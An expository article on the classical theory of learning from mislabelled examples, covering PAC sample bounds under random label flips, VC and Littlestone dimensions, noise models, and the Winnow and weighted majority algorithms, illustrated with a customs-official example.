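# Learning from mislabelled examples: the classical theory and its use in deep learning

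## What does it mean to learn from a teacher who makes mistakes?

In machine learning, a learner sees examples, each with an answer attached, and has to work out the rule that connects the examples to the answers. When examples are mislabelled, some of the answers are wrong, and nothing marks which ones. The "teacher" who supplies the answers may be a person, a measuring instrument or a database of old records. Computer scientists have studied this problem formally since the 1980s, mostly for yes-or-no questions.

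*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates the problem with a new customs official who has to recognise smugglers on sight, from visible attributes such as hairstyle and nervousness. During a training period, the staff search every traveller thoroughly, so the official sees each person's attributes and then finds out whether that person was smuggling. At the end of the period, the official settles on a rule.

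The *target* is the correct rule, the one that really separates smugglers from everybody else. The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules from which the official chooses, and N is its size when it is finite. Travellers arrive at random, according to a fixed distribution that the official does not know, and each one comes with a *label*: smuggler or not. Angluin and Laird assumed that the visible attributes suffice to tell smugglers from other people exactly, and that the target belongs to the hypothesis class. (Without those assumptions the problem becomes *agnostic learning*, where the learner competes with the best rule in the class, however the labels arise.)

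The *error* of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the target about the next random traveller. In the standard definition, *probably approximately correct (PAC) learning* means producing, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is below ε, whatever the target and whatever the distribution. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why both parameters are needed. The tolerance ε allows some error because very rare kinds of traveller may never turn up in training, and δ allows for occasional failure because the training period might fall in an unusual week and give an unrepresentative sample.

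For the customs post, Angluin and Laird chose ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02. They described this as spotting smugglers at least 80% of the time, with 98% certainty that one training period is enough. This slightly overstates the guarantee, because error is measured over all travellers. If one traveller in a hundred smuggles, the rule "nobody is a smuggler" has an error of 0.01, well within the limit, yet it catches no smugglers. A customs service would want a much smaller ε.

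### Why clean labels make learning easy

Suppose for now that every search gives the right answer. Then, for any finite hypothesis class, it is enough to search m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) random travellers and output any rule that agrees with all the results.

1. Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule agrees with one random traveller's label with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The travellers are independent, so a bad rule agrees with all m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
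3. For the chosen m, e^(−εm) equals δ/N.
4. The target is not bad, so the class contains at most N − 1 bad rules. The chance that even one of them agrees with the whole sample is less than N − 1 times δ/N, and so less than δ.

The target agrees with every correct label, so there is always at least one rule to output. With probability greater than 1 − δ, none of the remaining rules is bad.

The method is practical because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Suppose the official records 20 yes-or-no attributes and considers every rule that joins some of them with "and", such as "nervous and not carrying a suitcase". Each attribute can appear plainly, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3^20 such rules, about 3.5 billion. At ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the formula gives 130 travellers. Doubling the number of attributes to 40 squares the number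 of rules but raises the requirement only to 240. Greater accuracy increases the requirement more, since cutting ε to 0.02 multiplies either figure by ten.

The proof gives no method for finding a rule that agrees with the sample, and trying billions of rules one by one may take too long. The computing time needed is a separate question from how many examples provide enough information.

### What one wrong label does

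The procedure fails as soon as a label is wrong, because it permanently discards the target for disagreeing with that label.

If the official discards every rule that disagrees with a label, one false label may leave no rules at all. For example, suppose two innocent travellers have identical attributes, but someone has hidden contraband in one traveller's bag. The official labels that traveller "smuggler" and the other "not a smuggler", and no rule based on their attributes can fit both labels. In other samples, a wrong rule survives because it happens to fit the false label. This is arguably worse, because the official gets no warning.

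The errors don't have to be frequent, either. If 5% of the searches reach the wrong conclusion, the chance that 130 labels are all correct is roughly one in 800.

Methods designed for one class of rules can fail in ways specific to that class. In the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, Kearns and Vazirani (1994) examine the usual method for learning "and" rules, which starts with every possible condition and removes each one that some positive example fails to meet. Suppose the customs post uses this method and the correct rule is "nervous and travelling alone". If a calm father travelling with his three children is labelled a smuggler because of planted contraband, the method removes both correct conditions. Correctly labelled smugglers will eventually cause it to remove the irrelevant conditions too, leaving a rule with no conditions, which flags everybody. More data cannot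 repair the rule, because the method never restores a condition.

Wrong labels also separate a rule's error, which is how often its answers differ from the target's, from its *disagreement rate*, which is how often they differ from the labels the learner is shown. With clean labels, the two are equal. The official wants a low error but can only observe disagreements, and if the searches are unreliable, even the target has a disagreement rate above zero. Most of the theory of noisy labels concerns when the disagreement rate is a safe guide to the error.

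### Classes with infinitely many rules

Counting the possible rules doesn't help when there are infinitely many, as there are when a rule can set thresholds on a continuous quantity. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses the example of learning what "medium build" means for men. The target is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height, covering 150 to 185 pounds and 5'4" to 6'0". The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains the positive examples it has seen.

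This works with clean labels for a reason one can picture. Inside the true rectangle, mark a strip along each of the four sides, wide enough to hold probability ε/4. If the sample contains a point in every strip, the learner's rectangle misses less than ε in total. A sample of (4/ε) ln(4/δ) makes that happen with probability at least 1 − δ, which is 106 men at the customs official's settings. (One 300-pound man wrongly labelled "medium" would stretch the rectangle far to the right, so the method is as fragile as the last one.)

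Blumer and colleagues treated all such classes together by using a measure of richness that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had introduced for pattern recognition. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them yes or no, it contains a rule that produces that labelling. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither of any two distinct points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have dimension 4, and axis-aligned boxes in n dimensions have dimension 2n. A finite class of N rules has dimension at most log₂ N, since shattering d points takes 2^d different rules. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite dimension because it shatters finite sets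 of any size.

Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable from some fixed number of clean examples, whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. Any rule in the class that agrees with the sample is then good enough, once the sample size reaches the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). For the rectangles this comes to 964 examples, nine times as many as the strip argument requires, because the formula covers every such class. Laird later showed that the same classes remain learnable when random errors corrupt the labels.

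The VC dimension also affects whether wrong labels can be detected. When a sample is larger than the VC dimension, some labellings of it fit no rule in the class, so errors can produce a contradiction. When the dimension is infinite, there are samples of every size on which the class can fit any labels, including false ones, and a perfect fit on such a sample is no evidence that the rule is right.

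### Two ways to judge a learner

In PAC learning, a learner is judged only by the rule it finally outputs. The idea comes from Valiant (1984), *A Theory of the Learnable*, though the original definition differed from the modern one. Valiant's learner could call two routines. EXAMPLES returned random positive examples, and ORACLE answered whether a case chosen by the learner was positive. Valiant used a single number h where the modern definition uses ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner had to output a rule that never labelled a negative case as positive and that missed at most a 1/h share of the positive cases. From the start, the definition also limited the learner's running time, which could grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

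Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, replaced the separate training period with a series of trials. In each trial the learner receives one case, predicts its label, and then finds out whether the prediction was right. The score is the total number of wrong predictions, and a *mistake bound* is a limit on that number that holds for every sequence of cases. The best bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee for a class is now called the Littlestone dimension. Littlestone credited essentially the same model to a 1972 paper by Barzdin and Freivald.

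A PAC guarantee is like inspecting the customs official at the end of training, while a mistake bound is like keeping a tally of errors from the first day at the desk. Each standard is stricter in one respect. A mistake bound holds even if an opponent chooses the cases and their order, but it doesn't limit when the mistakes occur, since the opponent can repeat one easy case a thousand times before showing anything new. A PAC guarantee requires cases to arrive at random, but it covers the learner's performance at a known point in training. Littlestone noted that a learner with a mistake bound can be turned into one that does well by Valiant's PAC standard.

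A teacher's errors affect the two models differently. In PAC learning, they corrupt the training sample, but the learned rule is still judged against the target. In the trial-by-trial model, they corrupt the feedback, so a learner may predict correctly and be told it was wrong, and we have to decide whether to count that as a mistake.

### Kinds of mistake

How much harm a wrong label does depends on how it came about, and theorists have formalised quite a few possibilities. The table follows the classification in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026). The symbol η stands for the *noise rate*, the probability that an example is open to corruption.

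| Kind of error | What happens | Usual condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Every label flips with the same probability η | η below 1/2 |
| Class-conditional noise | The flip probability depends only on the true class | The two flip rates add up to less than 1 |
| Massart noise | The flip probability varies from example to example | It never exceeds a bound below 1/2 |
| Tsybakov noise | The flip probability varies and may come arbitrarily near 1/2 | Examples with rates near 1/2 are rare |
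| Malicious classification noise | With probability η, an adversary picks the label | η below 1/2 |
| Malicious noise | With probability η, an adversary may replace the input and the label | η below ε/(1 + ε) |
| Nasty noise | An adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace | A fixed budget of replacements |

Most of these kinds of noise can occur at the customs post. If searches go wrong at the same rate for everyone, the result is random classification noise. If officers overlook hidden goods more often than they accuse innocent people, the noise is class-conditional. If some stashes are better hidden than others, the probability of a wrong label varies between travellers, and Massart or Tsybakov noise describes the errors better. Angluin and Laird themselves gave the example of malicious noise, in which a band of smugglers sometimes walk through empty-handed or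 plant contraband on other people to confuse the official during training.

The conditions in the last column differ widely. With random flips, the problem is solvable at any noise rate below 1/2, where the labels carry no information. With malicious noise, no learner can succeed once the noise rate reaches roughly the error rate it is aiming for. Diochnos classes nasty noise with deliberate data poisoning rather than with noise, because the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, whereas in the other models chance decides which examples are exposed to corruption.

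### Where the theory came from

Statisticians studied unreliable labels first. Vladimir Vapnik's 1982 book on estimating dependencies from data allowed the classification of an example to vary at random, and gave a method for finding the rule that best accounts for such data. Angluin and Laird pointed out that this rule can differ from the correct rule behind the data.

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, brought errors into the new PAC framework, starting with the hardest kind, in which an adversary writes some of the examples. A modified version of Valiant's 1984 algorithm still succeeded if the adversary wrote only a very small fraction of them.

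Experimenters were studying the question at the same time. J. R. Quinlan built decision trees, which classify a case through a sequence of questions about its attributes, and *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) described ways to adapt the method to noisy or incomplete information. In a separate study that year, Quinlan corrupted the attributes and the labels independently, at varying rates, and found, by Angluin and Laird's account, that wrong labels generally did more damage than wrong attributes.

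Philip Laird's doctoral thesis at Yale, *Learning from Good Data and Bad*, followed in 1987, and his 1988 paper with Dana Angluin drew on it. Angluin and Laird assumed that labels are flipped at random, which is a milder kind of error than Valiant's adversary can introduce. Their learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, whereas the clean-label procedure requires a rule that agrees with all of them. George Shackelford and Dennis Volper found independently, in an unpublished 1987 manuscript, that this change is enough for finite classes.

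## How many noisy examples are enough?

Suppose the labels at the customs post have random classification noise at a rate η below 1/2. Angluin and Laird's Theorem 2 gives a number of examples after which the rule with the fewest disagreements is probably close to the target. This leaves aside how long it may take to find that rule.

### Random flips keep the rules in order

Take any rule and call its error d. A traveller's label can contradict the rule in two ways. Either the rule is wrong about the traveller and the search is right, which has probability d(1 − η), or the rule is right and the search is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. Adding the two gives the rule's disagreement rate:

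d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The target has d = 0, so its disagreement rate is exactly η. For every other rule the rate rises in a straight line with the error, and the slope 1 − 2η is positive whenever η is below 1/2. So random flips don't change the ranking of the rules. If one rule has a smaller error than another, it also has a lower disagreement rate. Diochnos notes that this remains true when the target lies outside the hypothesis class, in which case the rule with the lowest disagreement rate is still the best one available. (It does depend on every traveller having the same flip probability. With uneven rates the order can change.)

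Noise does squeeze the rules closer together. With clean labels, a bad rule (here, one with an error of ε or more) has a disagreement rate at least ε above the target's. With noisy labels the gap can be as small as ε(1 − 2η). For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 travellers, the expected counts look like this:

| Noise rate | Disagreements of the target | Disagreements of a rule with error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
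| 0.2 | 200 | 260 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 420 |

In the last row, chance variation can easily hide the difference. The number of false labels among 1,000 travellers typically varies by about 15 in either direction, and if the class contains a million rules, some bad ones will probably look better than they are.

### From the gap to a sample size

The proof works out how large the sample has to be before luck is unlikely to close the gap. These steps follow Diochnos's presentation.

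1. Write s = ε(1 − 2η) for the gap. Suppose every rule's observed disagreement rate, in the sample, is less than s/2 away from its true rate. Then the target's observed rate is below η + s/2 and every bad rule's is above it, so no bad rule can have the fewest disagreements.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. For one rule and m travellers, the chance of straying by s/2 or more is at most 2e^(−ms²/2).
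3. The chance that at least one of the N rules strays that far is at most N times as large, 2N·e^(−ms²/2). This step is called a union bound.
4. That quantity is at most δ once m reaches 2 ln(2N/δ)/s².
5. The official doesn't know η, only an upper bound η_b. Putting η_b in place of η makes the gap look smaller than it is, so the sample comes out larger than necessary, which is safe.

The result is that the following number of examples is enough:

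m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

The chosen rule may not be the target, since several good rules may have nearly the same disagreement rate. The theorem only guarantees that the chosen rule's error is below ε.

The official's 20 yes-or-no attributes allow 2^20 rules, a little over a million, that require some of the attributes and ignore the rest. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the clean-label formula (1/ε) ln(N/δ) gives 169 travellers. Theorem 2 gives about 9,750 if up to 20% of the searches may go wrong, and about 87,800 if the limit is 40%.

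### How much of that is the price of noise?

A factor of 21 in the 58-fold increase in travellers comes from the method of proof, not from the 20% noise. Theorem 2 gives about 3,510 travellers even with η_b = 0, although 169 are enough when every label is correct.

Angluin and Laird knew that their bound was loose, and they reported that Laird's thesis contained a better one, in which the sample size depends on 1/ε rather than 1/ε². The better bound needs fewer examples because its proof compares each bad rule directly with the target on the same travellers, whereas the proof above estimates every rule's disagreement rate separately.

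A bad rule with error d disagrees with the target on about a share d of the travellers. Only those travellers affect the comparison, because the two rules give the same answer for everyone else. Each traveller scores +1 if the label matches the target but not the bad rule, −1 if it matches the bad rule but not the target, and 0 if the two rules agree. The bad rule can fit the labels at least as well as the target only if the total score is zero or less.

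For any z of at least 1, the chance of that is at most the m-th power of the average of z^(−score). The choice z = √((1 − η)/η) makes this average as small as possible, and its value is then 1 − d(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))). Adding up over fewer than N bad rules, each with d at least ε, gives this sufficient sample size:

m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η_b(1 − η_b))))

When η_b = 0, this formula reduces to the clean-label one, so any difference between its value at a given η_b and 169 is due to noise. For the million rules above, the two bounds compare as follows, rounded to three figures.

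| η_b | Theorem 2 | Direct comparison with the target | Direct comparison, as a multiple of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,510 | 169 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5,480 | 421 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 9,750 | 843 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 87,800 | 8,340 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 351,000 | 33,600 | 200 |

So noise multiplies the number of travellers needed by about 5 at a rate of 20% and about 50 at 40%. When η_b is close to 1/2, the multiplier is roughly 2/(1 − 2η_b)², which quadruples each time the distance to 1/2 halves. Theorem 2's bound is at least ten times larger than necessary throughout, and the gap grows as the official aims for greater accuracy. At ε = 0.01 and η_b = 0.2, Theorem 2 gives about 975,000 travellers and the direct comparison about 8,430.

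### Finding out how noisy the labels are

An official at a real customs post wouldn't know η_b in advance. The official can choose a rule without it, just by counting disagreements, but needs it to decide how many travellers to search. Angluin and Laird showed that the official can work out a usable bound from the labels, assuming only that η is below 1/2 and that the target belongs to the class.

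No rule has a disagreement rate below η, and the target's rate is exactly η. The lowest disagreement rate in the class is therefore equal to the noise rate, and the official can estimate it from a sample. The trouble is in knowing how precise the estimate has to be. If η is 0.49, an estimate that could be off by 0.05 can't justify any bound below 1/2. Angluin and Laird's procedure, which they called algorithm E, starts with a crude guess and refines it in rounds:

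1. In round r, guess that η_b = 1/2 − 1/2^(r+1). The guesses are 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 1/2.
2. Set a tolerance t equal to half the distance from the guess to 1/2, so 1/8, then 1/16, then 1/32. Draw a fresh sample, large enough that every rule's observed disagreement rate is probably within t of its true rate. By Diochnos's calculation, 2^(2r+3) ln(2^(r+1)N/δ) examples will do.
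3. Find the lowest observed disagreement rate. If it is below the guess minus t, stop and output the guess. If not, go to round r + 1.

If all the observed rates are within tolerance, the procedure cannot stop at a guess that is too low. When the guess is below η, every rule's observed rate is above η − t, and therefore above the guess minus t, so the test in step 3 fails.

The procedure must also eventually stop. The target's observed rate is below η + t, so the test must succeed once η + 2t is no larger than the guess, 1/2 − 2t. This happens once 4t ≤ 1/2 − η, where 4t = 1/2^r halves every round and 1/2 − η is fixed and positive. For η = 0.2 the procedure stops by round 2, and for η = 0.4 by round 4.

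The official can't tell in advance how many rounds there will be, and each round is another chance for an unlucky sample. Angluin and Laird therefore gave each successive round a smaller share of the permitted failure probability, δ. With δ/2 for the first round, δ/4 for the second and so on, the total stays below δ however many rounds there are.

With the million rules and η = 0.2, round 1 takes 584 travellers. The lowest observed rate will usually be close to 0.2, which is above 1/8, so the official goes on to round 2, which takes another 2,425 travellers. The lowest rate will usually be near 0.2 again, which is below the 5/16 that this round's test requires, so the procedure outputs 3/8.

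That bound is valid but loose. At η_b = 3/8, Theorem 2 gives about 56,200 travellers, compared with 9,750 for someone who knew the true rate. Diochnos proved that 1/2 − η_b is at least a quarter of 1/2 − η, so using η_b instead of η multiplies the sample size in Theorem 2 by at most 16. The official can get a tighter valid bound from the same data by adding the tolerance to the lowest observed rate. If that rate was 0.2, the new bound is 0.2 + 1/16, and Theorem 2 gives about 15,600 travellers.

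The estimation takes a smaller share of the examples as ε shrinks, because its sample size, of order ln(N/(δ(1 − 2η)))/(1 − 2η)², doesn't depend on ε.

The assumption that the target belongs to the class matters more here than it did for the ranking. Without it, the lowest disagreement rate depends on both the noise and the best rule's error. A lowest rate of 0.26 could come from 26% noise and a perfect rule, or from 20% noise and a best rule with error 0.1, and the disagreement counts alone are not enough to tell which.

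### Classes with infinitely many rules

The union bound is useless when N is infinite, but the VC dimension d can take its place (from here on, d means the dimension and no longer an error). One way to see how is to replace the infinite class with a finite list, chosen so that every rule in the class differs from some rule on the list about only a small share of the travellers, ε/2 for instance. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, cite a result by Richard Dudley that such a list need contain no more than about (1/ε)^(O(d)) rules. The logarithm of its length, which is what enters the sample size, then grows like d ln(1/ε). Applying Laird's analysis to the list gives a sample size of this order:

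(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

To draw up the list, the official would have to know how often each kind of traveller arrives, which a PAC learner normally doesn't know. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues removed this requirement in *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* (1997). They proved that for any class of VC dimension d, the learner can choose the rule in the whole class that disagrees with the fewest labels, given a sample of order d/(ε(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithmic factors.

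### Why no learner can do much better

The factor 1/(ε(1 − 2η)²) would remain even if the official used a method other than counting disagreements. Suppose the official has narrowed the choice to two rules that differ only in whether they flag people carrying violin cases. These people make up a tenth of the traffic, so if ε = 0.1, choosing the wrong rule counts as failure.

With clean labels, the official needs to see only one violin case, and 29 travellers are enough to include one with 95% probability. With noisy labels, the official has to take a majority vote over several violin cases. Reaching 95% confidence takes seven cases at η = 0.2 and 65 at η = 0.4, where the task is like telling a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 40% of the time. Only one traveller in ten carries a violin case, so the official needs to see roughly 70 travellers at η = 0.2 and 650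 at η = 0.4.

In general, telling the two coins apart takes a number of tosses proportional to ln(1/δ)/(1 − 2η)², and only about one traveller in every 1/ε provides a relevant toss. Together these give ln(1/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)²), and Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur proved a lower bound of this form, up to a constant factor.

With a richer class, the official may have to settle d separate questions, each about a different rare kind of traveller, and each needs its own vote. Hans Ulrich Simon proved the corresponding lower bound in *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts* (1993), for the more general problem in which every input has its own probability of a "yes". Random flips are the special case where that probability is 1 − η for smugglers and η for everybody else, and Simon's bound then grows like d/(ε(1 − 2η)²). Together, the two lower bounds match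 the upper bounds except for a factor of ln(1/ε).

Gentile and Helmbold showed that many natural classes do require this factor. They compared the information a learner needs with the information one example can supply. They divided a line into k stretches and each stretch into 1/(4ε) short pieces, and let the target label exactly one piece in each stretch "yes". To get within ε of the target, the learner must find at least about half of the right pieces, and finding each one takes about log₂(1/(4ε)) bits. At ε = 0.01, each stretch has 25 pieces, and finding the right one takes 4.6 bits.

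Each label supplies very little of this information. At ε = 0.01, a clean label gives at most 0.24 bits about the target, because 96% of the labels are an uninformative "no". The maximum falls to 0.045 bits with η = 0.2 and to 0.0045 with η = 0.4. These reductions, by factors of about 5 and 54, are close to the fivefold and fiftyfold increases in sample size in the table above, which came from a different argument.

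As ε shrinks, the information in a clean label falls in proportion to ε ln(1/ε), while the information in a noisy label falls in proportion to ε. With clean labels, this logarithm cancels the one in the number of bits needed, so this argument gives a minimum of order d/ε. With any fixed noise rate above zero, nothing cancels the logarithm in the number of bits, and the minimum is of order d ln(1/ε)/ε. Gentile and Helmbold pointed out that the same holds for half-spaces (rules that compare a weighted sum of the attributes with a threshold) and for axis-aligned boxes. Their bound applies even to a learner who knows the distribution of the inputs and the exact noise rate. So for these classes, noise multiplies the sample size by a factor that grows as ε shrinks, though slowly.

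### Sharper rates since 2024

Ehrenfeucht et al. showed in the 1980s, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, that any learner needs at least about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε clean examples. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) explains that, for some classes, a learner that outputs an arbitrary rule consistent with its sample needs more examples, with d ln(1/ε) in place of d.

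In 2016, Steve Hanneke found the first learner that reaches the minimum for every class, but its construction was complicated. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that a very simple learner also reaches it. This learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, finds a rule for each block that agrees with all its examples, and takes the majority vote of the three rules. But when labels are flipped at random, Gentile and Helmbold's bound shows that no learner can remove the logarithm for half-spaces or boxes.

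Other results from 2026 show how much the assumption of random flips helps. An agnostic learner tries to get its disagreement rate close to L*, the lowest in the class. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a learner that is optimal, up to constants, at every fixed value of L*. With n examples, its excess over L* is of order √(L*d/n) + d/n, omitting the terms for δ.

Suppose an official faces random flips but chooses the sample size using only the agnostic guarantee. Then L* = η, and a rule with error ε has a disagreement rate ε(1 − 2η) above L*. Solving for n gives about ηd/(ε²(1 − 2η)²) when ε is small, which has the same 1/ε² dependence as Theorem 2. In the agnostic setting, a rule can differ from the best one on a large share of the inputs and still have nearly the same disagreement rate. Under random flips it can't, because every difference adds the same amount to the disagreement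 rate, and this allows the faster 1/ε rate.

*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) settled how many examples are enough between these two cases. Tsybakov noise allows flip rates near 1/2 on a small share of the inputs, and a parameter α between 0 and 1 measures how small. The problem resembles learning with random flips when α is near 1 and the agnostic problem when α is near 0.

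Minimising disagreements was already known to work, but with a sample size that exceeded the best lower bound by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke and colleagues closed this gap after twenty years with an algorithm that divides the inputs into regions by how noisy they seem to be and limits the rule's disagreements in each region. The number of examples needed is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε^(2−α), where ε now stands for the excess disagreement rate.

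This formula has no logarithm, but it is consistent with Gentile and Helmbold's result for the milder case of random flips, which has one. The theorem covers only α strictly below 1, where the power of 1/ε is larger than in the random-flip bound and outgrows any logarithm.

These figures ignore computing time, and a learner that has to run fast may need more examples. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) studies half-spaces when every input lies at least γ from the boundary and the flip rates vary but stay below a known limit. With unlimited computing time, about 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough to bring the disagreement rate within ε of that limit. The paper's fast algorithm uses about 1/(γ²ε²), and earlier work had given evidence that any fast algorithm needs a number of examples that grows as 1/ε².

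## How many mistakes does a learner make when the feedback is sometimes wrong?

Sample size matters for an official who trains before starting work. In Littlestone's trial-by-trial model, the official has to make predictions from the first day and learns the verdict (the label) only after each one. An opponent may choose the travellers.

### When every verdict is right

Suppose the target is one of N rules and the feedback is always correct. For each example, the learner makes the prediction given by the majority of the rules that fit all the feedback so far. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong too, and the learner discards them. The target is never discarded, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. For the 2^20 rules that require some of 20 attributes and ignore the rest, the limit is 20 mistakes, however many examples the learner sees.

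For some classes this halving bound is much too high. Suppose there are a million rules, each flagging only one kind of traveller, and no two flag the same kind. The majority vote is "innocent" until the first mistake, after which only the rule that flagged that traveller remains. The official therefore makes at most one mistake, while log₂ N allows 19.

Littlestone found the exact number for every finite class by looking at the game from the opponent's side. Take four rules about bags, and travellers who carry one, two or three of them. The rules flag people with at least one bag, at least two, at least three, or four or more (which here means nobody). The opponent sends a traveller with two bags and declares the official's prediction wrong, whatever it was. The next traveller depends on that verdict:

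| Verdict on the two-bag traveller | Next traveller | Verdict | Rule that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | Three bags | Innocent | Four or more |
| Innocent | Three bags | Smuggler | At least three |
| Smuggler | One bag | Innocent | At least two |
| Smuggler | One bag | Smuggler | At least one |

The opponent can contradict the official both times, because each row fits some rule in the class. The official therefore makes two mistakes even though one of those rules fits all the verdicts.

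The travellers in the table form a binary tree, with the two-bag traveller at the root and one branch for each verdict. A class *shatters* such a tree if, for every path from the root to the end of a branch, some rule in the class gives the verdicts along that path. The *Littlestone dimension* (Ldim) is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. An opponent can force that many mistakes on any deterministic learner by moving down the tree, presenting the traveller at each node and following the branch opposite to the learner's prediction.

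Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than Ldim mistakes. For each traveller, it splits the surviving rules into those that give the label "smuggler" and those that give "innocent", and predicts with the group that has the larger Littlestone dimension, whereas halving follows the group with more rules. If the surviving rules have dimension k, the two groups can't both have dimension k, since joining their trees under the current traveller would give a tree of depth k + 1. So each mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1. After Ldim mistakes the dimension is 0, which means the remaining rules all agree and the algorithm can't err again.

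Halving and the optimal algorithm can make different predictions. Suppose five rules each flag a different kind of traveller (skiers, golfers and so on), and four more all flag violinists but differ on whether to flag cellists and harpists as well. When a violinist arrives, halving predicts "innocent", in line with the majority of five. If that is wrong, the four remaining rules split evenly on a cellist and then on a harpist, so halving can make two more mistakes, three in all. The optimal algorithm predicts "smuggler", because the four rules have dimension 2 and the five have dimension 1, and it never makes more than two mistakes with these nine rules.

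The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and at most log₂ N. The bag rules show that it can be much larger than the VC dimension. Their VC dimension is 1, since no rule flags a person with two bags and clears one with three. But with N thresholds instead of four, the opponent can keep sending the traveller in the middle of the remaining range, and the Littlestone dimension is log₂ N when N is a power of two. If the threshold can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, there is no mistake bound, although the class is easy to learn from random examples.

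### Winnow

Both methods have to track every surviving rule. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm avoids this when the rule has the form "flag anyone with at least one of these k attributes" and the official records n attributes but doesn't know which k matter.

1. Give every attribute a weight of 1, and flag a traveller whose attributes have a total weight above n/2.
2. After missing a smuggler, double the weight of every attribute the smuggler had.
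3. After accusing an innocent traveller, set the weight of every attribute that traveller had to zero.

Innocent travellers have none of the k attributes that matter, so step 3 never changes the weights of those attributes. Every missed smuggler has at least one of them, so step 2 doubles at least one of the k weights. No weight can pass n, because the official doubles weights only when they add up to n/2 or less. Each of the k weights therefore doubles at most log₂ n times, which limits the missed smugglers to k log₂ n. Each false accusation removes at least n/2 from the total weight. The total starts at n and gains at most n/2 with each missed smuggler, so there can be at most two more false accusations than missed smugglers. The official makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes in total.

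With three relevant attributes among 1,000, the official makes at most 61 mistakes, and with three among a million, at most 121. Winnow mattered because irrelevant attributes add so few mistakes. In experiments that Littlestone cited, the mistakes of a classical perceptron method, which learns weights by adding and subtracting, grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant attributes. Halving would make at most 27 mistakes with three relevant attributes among 1,000, but it would have to check 166 million rules for each traveller, while Winnow updates 1,000 weights.

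### What a false correction does

Halving, like the clean-label procedure, permanently discards every rule that disagrees with a verdict, so one false verdict can lead it to discard them all. In the bag example, suppose the target is "at least two" and a careless search clears a smuggler with three bags. Only "four or more" survives, and the next correct verdict on a smuggler with two or three bags removes that rule too.

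Winnow fails in a similar way. If the official rightly accuses a smuggler but the verdict is "innocent", step 3 sets the weights of the telling attributes to zero, and doubling cannot restore them. Littlestone pointed this out and offered a second version that divides the weights instead of setting them to zero. A sequel, Littlestone (1991), *Redundant Noisy Attributes, Attribute Errors, and Linear-Threshold Learning Using Winnow*, covers errors in the attributes themselves.

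### Reducing a rule's vote

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) applies the same repair to halving. Every rule starts with one vote, and the official predicts with the side that has more votes. After the official makes a mistake, each rule that disagreed with the verdict keeps only a fraction β of its vote. Setting β = 0 gives the halving algorithm. With any larger β, a single false verdict can't eliminate the target.

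Take β = 1/2. When the official errs, at least half of the total vote was on the wrong side, and that part shrinks by half, so the total falls to three quarters of its size or less. After M mistakes it is at most N(3/4)^M. Now let m be the number of verdicts that the best rule in the class contradicts. That rule still has a vote of at least (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Solving for M gives

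M ≤ (log₂ N + m) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (log₂ N + m)

For general β the bound is (log₂ N + m log₂(1/β)) / log₂(2/(1 + β)). With 2^20 rules and ten false verdicts, β = 1/2 guarantees at most 72 mistakes, where a mistake is any prediction that disagrees with the verdict, even if the verdict is false. The proof assumes nothing about where the verdicts come from. It also works if each rule is a prediction method that changes over time, and the later literature calls the members of such a pool *experts*.

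### Questions with lies

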